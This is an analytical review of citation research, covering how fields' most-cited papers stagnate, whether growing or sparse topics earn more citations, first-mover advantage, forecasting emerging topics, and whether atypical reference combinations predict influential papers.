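The most-cited article in molecular biology describes a dye-binding method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample. It appeared in 1976 and has been the most cited every year since 1982. Chu and Evans concede that molecular biology has hardly been stagnant over that time. People cite the article because they used the method, so it can stay at the top while the field's ideas about cells change completely.

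Methods like this probably dominate the lists of large subjects. Suppose a subject publishes 100,000 papers a year, split evenly among 100 topics. The leading paper in each topic receives 50 citations a year, while a statistical technique used in 1 per cent of the subject's papers receives 1,000. With a few dozen such techniques at the top, the subject's 50 most-cited papers would barely change even if every topic replaced its leading paper every year. A subject with only one topic has no methods shared across topics to hide this turnover.

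Chu and Evans defend using Web of Science subjects as their unit of analysis by saying that these match how journals and university departments are divided, and that departments control reading lists and promotion. That is a fair reason to care about a subject's canon, since someone hired by an engineering department has to impress engineers. But a researcher choosing between topics needs to know how quickly ideas change within each topic, and this defense doesn't show that they change more slowly when the surrounding subject is large.

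### Growth without overload

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) studied narrower areas in *The Gerontocratization of Science*. They used 14 sets of papers from OpenAlex, on topics such as cryptography, criminology and speech recognition, and two larger sets for neuroscience and sociology. Most of the OpenAlex sets contain between 75,000 and 210,000 papers from 1980 to 2019, or a few thousand a year. In every set, the yearly lists of the 50 most-cited papers became more similar over time and citations became more unequal. The papers that together received 80 per cent of citations made up a shrinking share of the literature, and their average age rose by almost five years in every set except neuroscience, where it fell until 2000 and then rose. Some of this ageing would be automatic if the 1980 starting date also applied to the cited papers, because no cited paper could then have been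 more than about five years old in 1985.

The trend over time also appears in areas much smaller than electrical engineering. To see whether growth alone could cause it, Houssard and colleagues built a simulation in which the number of new papers grows exponentially and each new paper cites ten earlier ones. Each reference has an 80 per cent chance of going to a paper that has already been cited, chosen with probability proportional to its citations so far. This is cumulative advantage, the tendency of well-cited papers to attract more citations because they are well cited. The other 20 per cent of references go to uncited papers chosen at random. A paper that nobody cites within two years can no longer be cited.

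Faster growth in the simulation made citations more unequal and the top 50 more stable. When two simulated fields were the same size, the one that had grown faster had the more stable canon, so the canon of a small but quickly expanding field may be harder to enter than the field's size suggests. Houssard and colleagues argue that when too many new papers arrive at once, each gets too few early citations to compete with papers that are already highly cited.

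The simulated researchers choose references by the same rule whether there are a thousand papers or fifty thousand. If a canon can harden without anyone changing how they read, a hardened canon is not evidence that readers have resorted to shortcuts. The simulation does assume that attention is limited, since every paper has ten references and only about two go to unknown work, but it makes it unnecessary to assume that readers also behave differently in a crowded field.

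Some evidence still supports that claim. In the real data, the proportion of references that went to previously uncited papers fell slightly over the years, which a fixed rule wouldn't produce. In Chu and Evans's data, the engineers also cited top papers more often as their field grew, though larger counts may have inflated that result. Houssard and colleagues mention search engines as another possible cause of the decline and acknowledge that they haven't measured how much growth contributes compared with other causes.

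Their simulation has the same counting problem. When the simulated literature reaches 5,000 papers, a field without exponential growth is adding 150 papers a year, while one growing as fast as biochemical engineering, the fastest-growing area in their data, is adding roughly 750. The faster-growing field therefore produces about five times as many citations a year, which alone would make its yearly rankings steadier. The paper has since appeared in a journal as *The gerontocracy of science* (2026), with the same main findings.

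### Older scientists and harder language

Two lines of work from 2026 suggest causes that have little to do with the number of papers. The first is a study of ageing scientists, co-authored by James Evans and summarised in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). It found that younger scientists are more likely to replace established ideas, while older ones are better at linking existing ideas in new ways. The study covered 12.5 million careers, and the average age of the papers a scientist cites rose by about a month with each year the scientist aged (Pittwire, 2026). This direct effect looks too small to explain a canon that has aged by almost five years. Even if the average scientist were ten years older than in 1980, their references would be less than a year older. Older scientists could still slow turnover in other ways, for instance as reviewers.

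Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, followed new concepts in biomedical papers and measured how much the papers that adopted a concept differed from those that introduced it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than concepts from 1980. They argue that newer ideas build on more layers of earlier work, so scientists describe them in more specialised language, which outsiders find hard to follow. In their data, concepts whose authors used more common words did spread further.

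This could account for much of the pattern that Chu and Evans attribute to interference. In a subject with a hundred topics, an idea has to reach people outside its own topic to enter the canon, and it may fail because they can't understand it, even if it has few rivals. If so, publishing fewer papers would help little. However, Berkes and Gaetani measure how ideas spread between areas, not how often an area replaces its leading papers.

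### Submissions to a computer science conference

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is now dealing with the kind of flood of papers that the overload argument describes. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. AI tools have since made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems, even for authors who don't understand them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027 and feared that it could no longer discuss them properly, so it limited each author to five. In November 2026 the public list of submissions nevertheless contained 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. The final number may be lower, because papers without an accompanying video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

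Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have also risen, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the area.

Some of STOC's new rules give reviewers shortcuts. Reviewers can see the authors' names, which the conference had hidden since 2023. They also get a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) welcomes the end of anonymity but raises the concern that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. None of this shows that theoretical computer science will keep its canon for longer, and testing that will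 take years of citation data.

The STOC case also differs from the growth that Chu and Evans studied. Between 1960 and 2014, more papers generally meant more researchers, who could also read and review. STOC's submissions doubled within a year, and the number of experts able to judge them can't have grown nearly as fast, so each reviewer's load may be heavier than anything in the historical data. But STOC lets its reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work. If that works well, each will get through more papers, whereas the overload argument assumes that a reader's capacity stays about the same.

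## Are papers on sparse topics cited more or less than papers on popular ones?

Most papers never enter a canon, whatever the size of their field, so the number of citations an ordinary paper gets is more relevant to most authors. On average, papers on sparse topics seem to get about as many citations as papers on popular ones. Whether a topic grows after the paper comes out matters much more than how popular it was at the time.

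### Why growth matters and size doesn't

Suppose each paper on a topic cites ten papers from the topic's previous two years.

| Topic | Papers in years 1, 2 and 3 | Citations given in year 3 | Papers sharing them | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and static | 100, 100, 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Large and static | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Doubling every year | 100, 200, 400 | 4,000 | 300 | 13.3 |

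The two static topics average the same number of citations per paper, even though one is ten times as large as the other. In the doubling topic, the citations from 400 new papers are divided among only 300 older ones.

This advantage ends soon after the growth does. If the third topic levels off at 400 papers a year, its average returns to 5 within two years. If its output then halves, the average falls to 2.5. Someone who joins a popular topic at its peak therefore gets none of the benefit its earlier authors had.

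Figures in *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) imply that papers in a field growing by 5 per cent a year get about 8 per cent more citations than papers in a static field, and that papers in a field growing by 20 per cent a year get 31 per cent more.

Sjögårde and Didegah (2021), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, studied whether papers from 2015 got more citations if their topics were growing. They used citation links to group papers into about 4,500 topics in eight disciplines, then compared each topic's output in 2016–18 with its output in 2013–15. In every discipline, papers in faster-growing topics got more citations, even after they adjusted for the journal and the numbers of authors and references. A psychology paper's odds of getting more than three citations were three times as high when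 its topic's output doubled as when it stayed level. In political science and economics, the odds were 1.7 times as high.

Some of the link between a topic's growth and its papers' citations could arise because important papers cause their topics to grow. But Sjögårde and Didegah point out that only a few early papers can have caused such growth, and that mediocre papers that happened to appear early would gain citations too.

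### First-mover advantage

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, calculated how large the advantage of being early should be if citations depended only on cumulative advantage. In the model, new papers choose their references with probability proportional to each older paper's citations so far plus a constant r. The quality of the papers plays no part. If t is a paper's place in the sequence of publication, from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest, its expected number of citations is

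r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1)

where α measures how steeply the number of papers falls as citation counts rise. Newman fitted the model to 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that took off in the late 1990s, and got r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With these values, a paper 1 per cent of the way through the sequence can expect about 227 citations, one at 10 per cent about 32, and one halfway through fewer than 5.

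The real citations followed a similar pattern. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. The last figure means little, because those papers had only just come out. The gap between the first two groups is more informative, since the second group appeared only a little later, but it is probably somewhat inflated. Newman built the dataset from five early papers already known to be well cited and the papers that cited them, and those five raise the first group's average.

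*Constructing BERT Models* (2026) counted the citations that papers on variants of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, received in their first three years. Papers on the earliest variants got about 50 per cent more citations than papers on the latest generation. This gap is much smaller than the fourfold gap in network theory.

Being early did not help in every field Newman examined. Papers on strange matter, a subject in particle physics, showed a first-mover effect about as large as his model predicted, but papers on adult neural stem cells showed none. Newman attributes this to the established stem-cell literature, which competed with the first papers on adult cells for citations. Early papers on a sparse topic in a mature field may therefore gain no citation advantage, even if the topic grows.

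Papers published late in a field's development can also do well. Newman compared each network paper's citations with those of other network papers published at about the same time. The paper that stood out most was from 2006 and had only 63 citations. By this measure, it ranked slightly above a founding paper with 2,623.

Newman jokes that a scientist who wants fame should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field instead of an outstanding one in this year's. This may be good career advice for anyone who can predict that field, but it is a poor guide to counterfactual impact because someone else would probably have written a similar paper soon afterwards.

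### Who writes the early papers

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) followed 72 fields on the preprint server arXiv, using the subject tags that authors choose. Each field's share of all preprints rose to a peak and then declined more slowly. The researchers divided this curve into five stages, from creation (the first 2.5 per cent of a field's activity) to late decay.

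Papers from the creation stage had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in late decay. They also combined more distant subjects, and their authors had worked in about 17 fields over their careers, compared with about 8 for those who published in late decay. Part of the difference in team size may reflect the general growth of scientific teams over those decades.

The early authors also seemed to be near the start of their careers, but this could easily be an artefact. Singh and colleagues could only trace authors with an ORCID, an identifier introduced in 2012. Someone who posted a preprint in 1993 appears in these data only if they were still active about twenty years later, so the preprint is bound to fall early in their career.

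Citations were highest in the second stage, adoption, when the field was growing but had not yet peaked. This held when the researchers counted only citations from each paper's first five years. The first papers on a topic may therefore be cited less than those that follow once other people become interested. However, the count includes only citations from other arXiv preprints, and arXiv was small when many of these fields began.

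### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 11,539 topics associated with winners of 405 scientific prizes. They matched each with five topics from the same discipline that had no associated prize but had grown similarly in papers, citations and researchers over the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, researchers were publishing 40 per cent more papers on the prizewinning topics than on the matched ones. The prizewinning topics were also receiving 33 per cent more citations and attracting 37 per cent more newcomers. Citations per researcher were only 7.75 per cent higher, so most of the extra citations accompanied growth in the number of researchers and papers.

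The prizes may not have caused the growth. Juries might choose topics that experts already expect to grow, and the researchers describe their design as non-causal. They found that funding from the US National Institutes of Health could not explain the difference in the topics for which they had data.

For someone choosing a topic, the matching is perhaps more informative than the prizes. The prizewinning topics and their matches had similar records of papers and citations for ten years before they diverged, so those records did not predict which topics would grow more. Even a prize was an unreliable sign, as only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches.

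### Sparse and active areas of economics

Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, distinguishes sparse areas with little new work from those that are filling up quickly. A language model summarised the full text of each paper, and other models converted the summaries into positions in a space where similar papers lie close together. Wu then measured how far each of 52,766 papers from 1996–2015 was from earlier work, and how much the area around it had filled up in the years before publication. Wu split both measures at the median to give four groups of papers.

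| Neighbourhood at publication | In top 25% for citations | Disruption score above 0 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense and quiet | 18.1% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Sparse and quiet | 19.7% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| Dense and recently active | 29.1% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Sparse and recently active | 32.5% | 20.2% | 5.5% |

The citation threshold is set relative to papers from the same year and branch of economics. Sparseness raises a paper's chance of reaching it by only 2 to 3 percentage points, while recent activity raises that chance by 11 to 13. Sparseness is the strongest factor in disruption, nearly doubling its rate.

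Sparse neighbourhoods are more often quiet than active. About 30 per cent of the papers were in sparse, quiet neighbourhoods and 20 per cent in sparse, active ones, and the proportions were reversed for dense neighbourhoods. After weighting for these proportions, about 25 per cent of papers were hits in both sparse and dense neighbourhoods. Papers in sparse neighbourhoods have a small advantage, but it is cancelled out because more of them are in quiet neighbourhoods, which is a larger disadvantage.

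Wu suggests that sparseness and activity reinforce each other, because papers with both were the most likely to be both highly cited and disruptive. The numbers don't really support this. If being highly cited and being disruptive were unrelated within that group, 6.6 per cent of its papers would be both (32.5 per cent of 20.2 per cent), but only 5.5 per cent were.

The disruption result needs some caution, because standard references tend to lower scores in dense areas and the comparison of the four groups doesn't control for the length of reference lists. Wu also stresses that all the results are associations. More capable economists may prefer active areas, in which case a given economist would gain less from moving to one than the differences in the table.

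Even so, this is the most useful of these studies for someone choosing a topic, because it measures activity before publication, which an author could in principle have known when the paper came out. Sjögårde and Didegah instead measure growth over the three years after publication.

### Why successful topics mislead

Researchers who enter a small topic early benefit if it grows, but gain no particular advantage if it stays small. People who argue for small topics tend to point to ones that are now large, such as network theory. This is survivorship bias, because they leave out the topics that never grew.

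The same bias affects much of the research. Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept only those with a clear rise and fall over at least ten years. Sjögårde and Didegah excluded topics with 15 or fewer papers in either three-year period because growth rates in tiny topics are erratic. This removed about one paper in seven, including any in topics that had nearly died out by 2018. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) describe how scattered groups of co-authors join into one connected community, using nine fields where this happened. Their earlier work included an exception, cold fusion, whose network of co-authors did not become denser as it grew.

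Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Novelty*, examined 40,707 papers in research on charities and non-profit organisations, including papers that introduced topics no one else took up. On average, introducing a topic brought no extra citations over five years. Papers seemed to gain citations when others took up their new topics, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The size of the bias depends on how often topics grow. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) reports that 1.7 per cent of topics in the medical database PubMed triple their yearly output within three years, while 9.4 per cent shrink by at least 30 per cent. Suppose an early paper gets 30 citations if its topic triples, 5 if it shrinks and 10 otherwise. Someone who looks back only at the topics that tripled sees an average of 30 citations, but the expected number for a randomly chosen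 topic is 9.9.

### Can anyone pick the topics that will grow?

The expected reward would be higher if researchers could tell in advance which topics will grow. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to predict growth among 223 topics at five AI conferences. They looked for topics that were new, growing fast, present at several conferences and still fairly small in 2022. Of the 71 topics that met all their criteria, 19 (27 per cent) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5 per cent of all 223 topics. The criteria missed 11 of the 30 topics that at least tripled, including interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, which grew 4.4-fold. The criteria also selected topics that did not triple, such as federated learning and contrastive learning, which had been growing quickly in 2022 but levelled off.

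With the same invented citation numbers, and ignoring topics that shrank, the expected number of citations is 12.7 for an early paper on a random AI topic and 15.4 for one on a flagged topic. So forecasting helps, but 15.4 is still only about half the 30 estimated with hindsight. AI was also an unusually favourable setting, because the five conferences combined accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic that only kept its share would have grown by the same factor, most of the way to tripling.

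The test was also less strict than it sounds. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, but they got the idea for the criteria from five famous successes. These included large language models, which surged in 2023–25, the same period the criteria were meant to predict.

The way a study defines topics can also let in information from the future. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, grouped the literature into about 100,000 research communities by citation links, then forecast which would grow exceptionally. They warn that grouping older papers this way uses citations from later ones, so they also made forecasts for the years after they had fixed the groups.

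Gracia proposes fixing four things before anyone can know the outcome: the date, the list of candidate topics, the rule for success, and the success rate of random picks from the same list. The random success rate matters because it depends heavily on the list. Gracia's company has a program for detecting emerging topics, and for 2017–22, 85 of its 120 picks went on to triple and reach at least 100 papers a year. Random picks from all PubMed topics would have produced 1.8 successes, but random picks from the program's own shortlist would have produced 26.7. Gracia developed the program knowing these outcomes and has not published how it works. Six sealed lists of predictions, which Gracia plans to judge in early 2029 and early 2030, will be a better test.

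Those lists will test forecasts of how many papers a topic produces. To find out whether early entrants gain citations, researchers would also have to follow every paper on the candidate topics, including topics that died out, and compare these papers with ones that similar authors published on large topics in the same year.

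## Do unusual combinations of earlier work lead to influential papers?

Researchers have little control over whether their topic grows, but they choose which earlier work to build on. Many economists and sociologists follow Joseph Schumpeter in seeing new ideas as new combinations of old ones. If they are right, original papers might be recognizable by their use of sources that are rarely cited together. Across science as a whole, papers that cite mostly familiar combinations of sources and a few unusual ones are the most likely to become highly cited. The pattern is less reliable within individual fields, and it may reflect crossing disciplines more than originality.

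### Scoring pairs of journals

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers from 15,613 journals. They listed every pair of references in each paper, so a paper with 10 references has 45 pairs, and recorded which two journals each pair came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred among all the papers published in a given year.

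A raw count isn't very informative, because papers cite some journals far more than others. To estimate how often each pair would occur by chance, the researchers made ten copies of the whole citation network and shuffled the citations in each. Two citations could swap places only if their citing papers came from the same year and their cited papers did too. Every paper therefore kept its number of references, its number of citations and the timing of both, but its references no longer had anything to do with its subject. Each pair of journals then gets a z-score:

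z = (actual count − average count in the shuffled networks) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A positive score means the pair is conventional, occurring more often than chance would predict, and a negative score means it is atypical.

Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2017), in *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, apply the method to a 1995 paper on tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. These are some of its pairs:

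| Pair of journals | Actual count | Expected by chance | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Monthly Weather Review* with itself | 28,685 | 69 | 3,253 |
| *International Journal of Climatology* with itself | 402 | 0.1 | 1,340 |
| *Nature* and *Journal of Climate* | 2,720 | 1,392 | 47.3 |
| *Nature* and *Geographical Analysis* | 30 | 139 | −8.8 |
| *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* | 2,226 | 3,779 | −24.6 |

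Two numbers summarise each paper's z-scores. The median measures conventionality, and a paper counts as highly conventional if its median is in the upper half across all papers. The 10th percentile measures novelty. If it is below zero, about a tenth or more of the paper's pairs are atypical, and the paper has what Uzzi and colleagues call high tail novelty. The cyclone paper has high tail novelty because at least six of its 45 pairs score below zero.

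By these measures, most science is very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and fewer than 3 per cent had a median below zero. About 41 per cent had an atypical tail.

### Which papers become hits?

Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations over eight years put it in the top 5 per cent of the whole dataset. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

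| | With an atypical tail | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers with a conventional core and an atypical tail were hits nearly twice as often as the average paper. Those with an atypical tail but a less conventional core were hits only slightly more often than average.

In the table, an atypical tail adds 3.3 percentage points to the hit rate whether or not the paper is highly conventional, and high conventionality adds 3.8 points with or without the tail. Papers with both have the highest hit rate because they get both increases. Uzzi and colleagues emphasise the mix of novelty and convention, but the table doesn't show that the effect of either depends on the other.

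Most hits also come from outside this group. It contains only 6.7 per cent of papers, and these work out to about 12 per cent of the hits. Highly conventional papers with no atypical tail make up around 44 per cent of papers and about half of the hits. Most hits therefore have ordinary sources.

The same study is often cited for the claim that teams are more creative than individuals. An atypical tail appeared in 36.1 per cent of papers by one author, 39.8 per cent of papers by two and 49.7 per cent of papers by three or more. The difference between solo authors and teams of three or more is 13.6 percentage points, or 37.7 per cent in relative terms. Teams' papers were about as conventional at the median as other papers. These are raw percentages, and some of the gap could arise because solo authors are more common in some fields than in others.

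### Does the pattern hold within fields?

A citation threshold for the whole of science favours fields where papers get many citations. Uzzi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 243 separate fields and concluded that the pattern was nearly universal. Boyack and Klavans, who replicated the study in 2014 with Scopus data, disagreed. They found that conventional papers with an atypical tail had the highest hit rate in only 64.4 per cent of those fields, according to *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019). That is well above the 25 per cent expected if each of the four groups were equally likely to come first, but more than a third of the fields were exceptions. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), the link between citations and the mix of novelty and convention also became less prominent when Boyack and Klavans took account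 of disciplines.

They also objected that a few journals have too much influence on the scores. Three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4 per cent of all atypical combinations. Papers in every field cite *Nature*, so the shuffled networks pair it with journals from every field, and many of its real pairs occur less often than expected. For example, the cyclone paper cites a *Nature* article about cyclones in the western Pacific. Three of the paper's six negative scores come from pairing that article with cyclone articles in weather journals, so the method treats articles on the same subject as an atypical combination. The other three involve an article on transport networks, which really is an unusual source for a paper on cyclones.

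A z-score also depends on how large the counts are. Articles from the *International Journal of Climatology* appear together about 4,000 times as often as expected by chance, compared with about 400 times for *Monthly Weather Review*. *Monthly Weather Review* still gets the higher z-score because its pairing involves far more citations. Boyack and Klavans used a different statistic, but *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports that they still wanted measures that depend less on discipline and journal.

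Bradley and colleagues traced much of the problem to how Uzzi and colleagues shuffled references, which allowed a physics reference to be swapped with one from any other field. In a set of applied physics papers from 1985, shuffling across the whole database raised the number of references to work on genetics and heredity from 1 to 1,496. Compared with papers shuffled this way, almost any physicist who cites mainly physics looks highly conventional.

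Bradley and colleagues therefore shuffled references only within each of three areas: applied physics, immunology and metabolism. In immunology, 28.6 per cent of journal pairs switched between conventional and atypical. The nearly universal pattern also disappeared. In 1995, the immunology and metabolism papers most likely to be in the top 1 per cent for citations were highly conventional ones without an atypical tail. In applied physics, they were less conventional papers with an atypical tail. But the applied physics result was unstable. When hits were defined as the top 10 per cent, less conventional papers with an atypical tail had the highest hit rate in 1995, by 12.3 per cent to 10.9, but conventional papers with an atypical tail had the highest rate in 1985 and 2005.

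When Bradley and colleagues shuffled references across the whole database, they got the same pattern as Uzzi and colleagues. Shuffling across all of science shows whether a paper draws on sources outside its field, while shuffling within a field shows whether its sources are unusual for that field. Someone who has already chosen a field probably cares more about the within-field results, which differ across the three areas.

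The original result holds up in another database. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) applied the method to almost 38 million papers from Microsoft Academic Graph. Conventional papers with an atypical tail again had the highest hit rate, at 7.85 per cent for the 1990s. Their advantage has shrunk, with the hit rate falling from 9.08 per cent in the 1960s to 7.37 per cent in the 2000s. Ke and colleagues suggest that citing a field's canon may have become more important for a paper's success. Their study rules out a quirk of one database, but like the original it shuffles references across all of science, so it doesn't answer the objection about fields.

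### Unusual references and original ideas

Even a perfect measure of unusual references might not identify original work. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, argue that originality depends on how researchers combine earlier ideas as well as on which ones they use. They compare this with diamond and graphite, which are made of the same carbon atoms in different arrangements. Two papers could therefore have identical reference lists even if only one contains a new idea.

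One study tested Uzzi's measure on 230,854 physics articles, using subject codes instead of journals. The novelty score had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of how far apart a paper's cited fields are. The correlation was just as high after the references were shuffled, so it comes from the way the two measures are built. In this test, at least, the score mostly measures interdisciplinarity.

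They also looked at 61 articles that were connected with Nobel Prizes or appeared on the American Physical Society's lists of milestones. These had the same average novelty score as the other articles, and none was in the top 1 per cent. The papers that reported giant magnetoresistance, the effect behind modern hard disks, did not stand out. A great discovery may not have to come from unusual sources, but a score that misses such discoveries measures something narrower than originality.

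Fontana and colleagues found that physics articles that cited more diverse fields received more citations, but only up to a point. This resembles Uzzi's original finding, which is perhaps best summarized as papers firmly based in one area, with some sources from outside it, tending to get more citations.

Comparisons of novelty scores with expert judgement have had mixed results. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) describes a 2019 test in which Uzzi's score agreed with experts' assessments, but a rival score based on first-time pairs of journals did not. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test using H1 Connect, a website where biomedical experts recommend papers and tag them with their reasons. The researchers took *PLoS ONE* papers with tags that suggest novelty and matched each with an untagged paper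 from the same issue and discipline with the same number of authors.

Papers that experts tagged as interesting hypotheses or new drug targets had more atypical references by Uzzi's score, as one would hope. Those tagged as technical advances showed no clear difference, and those tagged as new findings had slightly more conventional references than the papers they were matched with. Zhao and colleagues also built a score from the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. This score was consistent with the experts' judgments on three of these four tags.

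None of this is strong evidence for either score. On Zhao and colleagues' own measure, new findings averaged 0.141 and their matches 0.135, a tiny gap compared with the variation among papers. They repeated the matching five times and pooled the results, so each tagged paper appears five times in the statistics, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Most of the untagged papers had no expert recommendation, so the comparison may partly reflect quality.

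Shi and Evans (2023) looked at the contents of papers as well as their references. They trained a model to predict which keywords and which cited journals would occur together. Papers with combinations the model had given a low probability were more often among the most cited 10 per cent. These surprising papers typically came from researchers who took a result to readers in a distant field. The findings suggest that the link between unusual combinations and citations isn't just an artefact of looking at journal pairs, and that crossing between disciplines accounts for much of that link.

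### Is novel work riskier?

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, searched each paper's references for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. They weighted each new pair by how little overlap there was between the journals usually cited alongside each one, and added up the weights to get the paper's novelty score. Among the 773,311 articles published in 2001, about 89 per cent of those they could score had no new pairs. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent of its subject.

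Over 14 years, highly novel papers received 12 per cent more citations than comparable papers with no new pairs, and their citation counts varied more. Their odds of finishing in the top 10 per cent of their subject, rather than the middle 80 per cent, were 16.8 per cent higher, and so were their odds of finishing in the bottom 10 per cent. If a paper with no new pairs has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in each of these groups, a highly novel one has about an 11.3 per cent chance, which is a smaller difference than the phrase "high risk, high reward" suggests.

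The effect was bigger for reaching the top 1 per cent. A highly novel paper's odds of doing so were 40 per cent higher, which raises a 1 per cent chance to about 1.4 per cent. This advantage came from citations in other fields. Highly novel papers were much more likely than others to be among the most cited outside their own field, but no more likely to be so within it.

Highly novel papers were slow to gain recognition. During their first two years, they were less likely than others to be in the top 1 per cent by citations, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Papers with a lower but positive novelty score took nine years to do so. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factors were 18 per cent lower than expected given the papers' field and other characteristics. Publication in these journals could slow recognition, but even highly novel papers in leading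 journals took longer to gain citations than other papers there. A hiring committee that counts two or three years of citations would therefore tend to undervalue this work.

Using first-time pairs has its own problems. One, which Fontana and colleagues warn about, is that a paper can score high because it cites a new journal. Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper that described an automated way to slice and image brain tissue. Its 19 cited journals form 171 pairs, nine of which were new. All nine include *Nature Materials*, which had only started publishing in 2002, so few papers had had time to cite it. The paper did combine a microscope with a cutting device in a new way, but its high score comes from its one reference to that journal.

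Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair only if at least one other paper reused it within three years. This condition favours combinations that caught on, although the team reports similar results without it.

Fontana and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. They shuffled the references of physics articles from 2005 and found that new pairs predicted citations at least as well after the shuffle as before it. The link between new pairs and citations may therefore come from the structure of the citation network rather than from anything the authors did. This weakens the case that new combinations cause success but doesn't refute it, because the estimates were imprecise and covered only one year of one discipline.

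Results from other measures are more consistent on the spread of outcomes than on the average. Ke and colleagues cite Fleming's work on patents, in which unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average but varied more in how many they received. Wang and colleagues mention a study of biomedical papers in which those with unusual pairs of subject terms were cited more broadly but less often.

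All these comparisons leave out projects that never led to a paper. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) tried to account for the risk of not publishing. They built a network of the chemicals mentioned in biomedical abstracts and sorted papers by whether they introduced new chemicals and links or studied known ones further. Papers that added something new were more likely to become highly cited, but the extra reward didn't make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. By this reasoning, scientists who mostly stick to known links are making a sensible career choice, even if science as a whole would benefit from more exploration.

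Novel projects may also have trouble getting funded. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned expert reviewers to medical research proposals. They measured a proposal's novelty, Wang and colleagues explain, by the fraction of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the scores weren't lower because novel proposals had been given harsher reviewers. But the experiment can't show whether reviewers were biased against novelty or correctly saw that the proposals were less likely to work.

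Evidence from real grant competitions fits either explanation. Ke and colleagues describe a study of the European Research Council in which applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win funding. In a Swiss programme, scientists whose work was more novel received lower ratings. Distinguishing bias from good judgement would require knowing how the rejected projects turned out.

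### New links that open gaps

Some new combinations seem to be much more productive than others. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* represents science as a network of concepts, in which two concepts become linked when they first appear in the same paper. Sometimes a new link completes a ring of concepts with no direct links across the middle. The study treats the empty middle as a knowledge gap opened by the paper that completed the ring.

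In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman showed that DNA molecules could solve a small case of the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Earlier papers had linked DNA computing to Hamiltonian paths only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman linked the two directly, which completed a ring of five concepts. In 1997, a paper on simulating Boolean circuits with DNA added a link across the ring and closed the gap in the middle.

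Only 0.84 per cent of papers opened a gap, about twice the share in a version of the data with shuffled concepts. Their odds of being in the top 1 per cent for citations were 57 per cent higher than those of papers with no new pair of concepts. More than a quarter of papers contained a new pair but opened no gap, and these were no more likely to reach the top 1 per cent than papers without a new pair. Gap-opening papers had fewer citations than other papers over five years but more over twenty.

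Here, smaller and less established teams were more likely to open gaps, whereas Uzzi and colleagues found more atypical references in papers with more authors. Whether larger teams produce more novel work therefore seems to depend on the type of novelty.

Hindsight may explain part of the advantage of gap-opening papers. They tend to link newer and less widely used concepts, and the main analysis takes its concepts from a list that Microsoft compiled long after most of the papers appeared. A subject that never caught on is unlikely to be on that list. The early papers that the study can identify would therefore mostly be on subjects that grew, and such papers tend to gain citations anyway. Hindsight probably isn't the whole explanation, because the findings on citations hold across eight sets of concepts, including some taken directly from papers' text.

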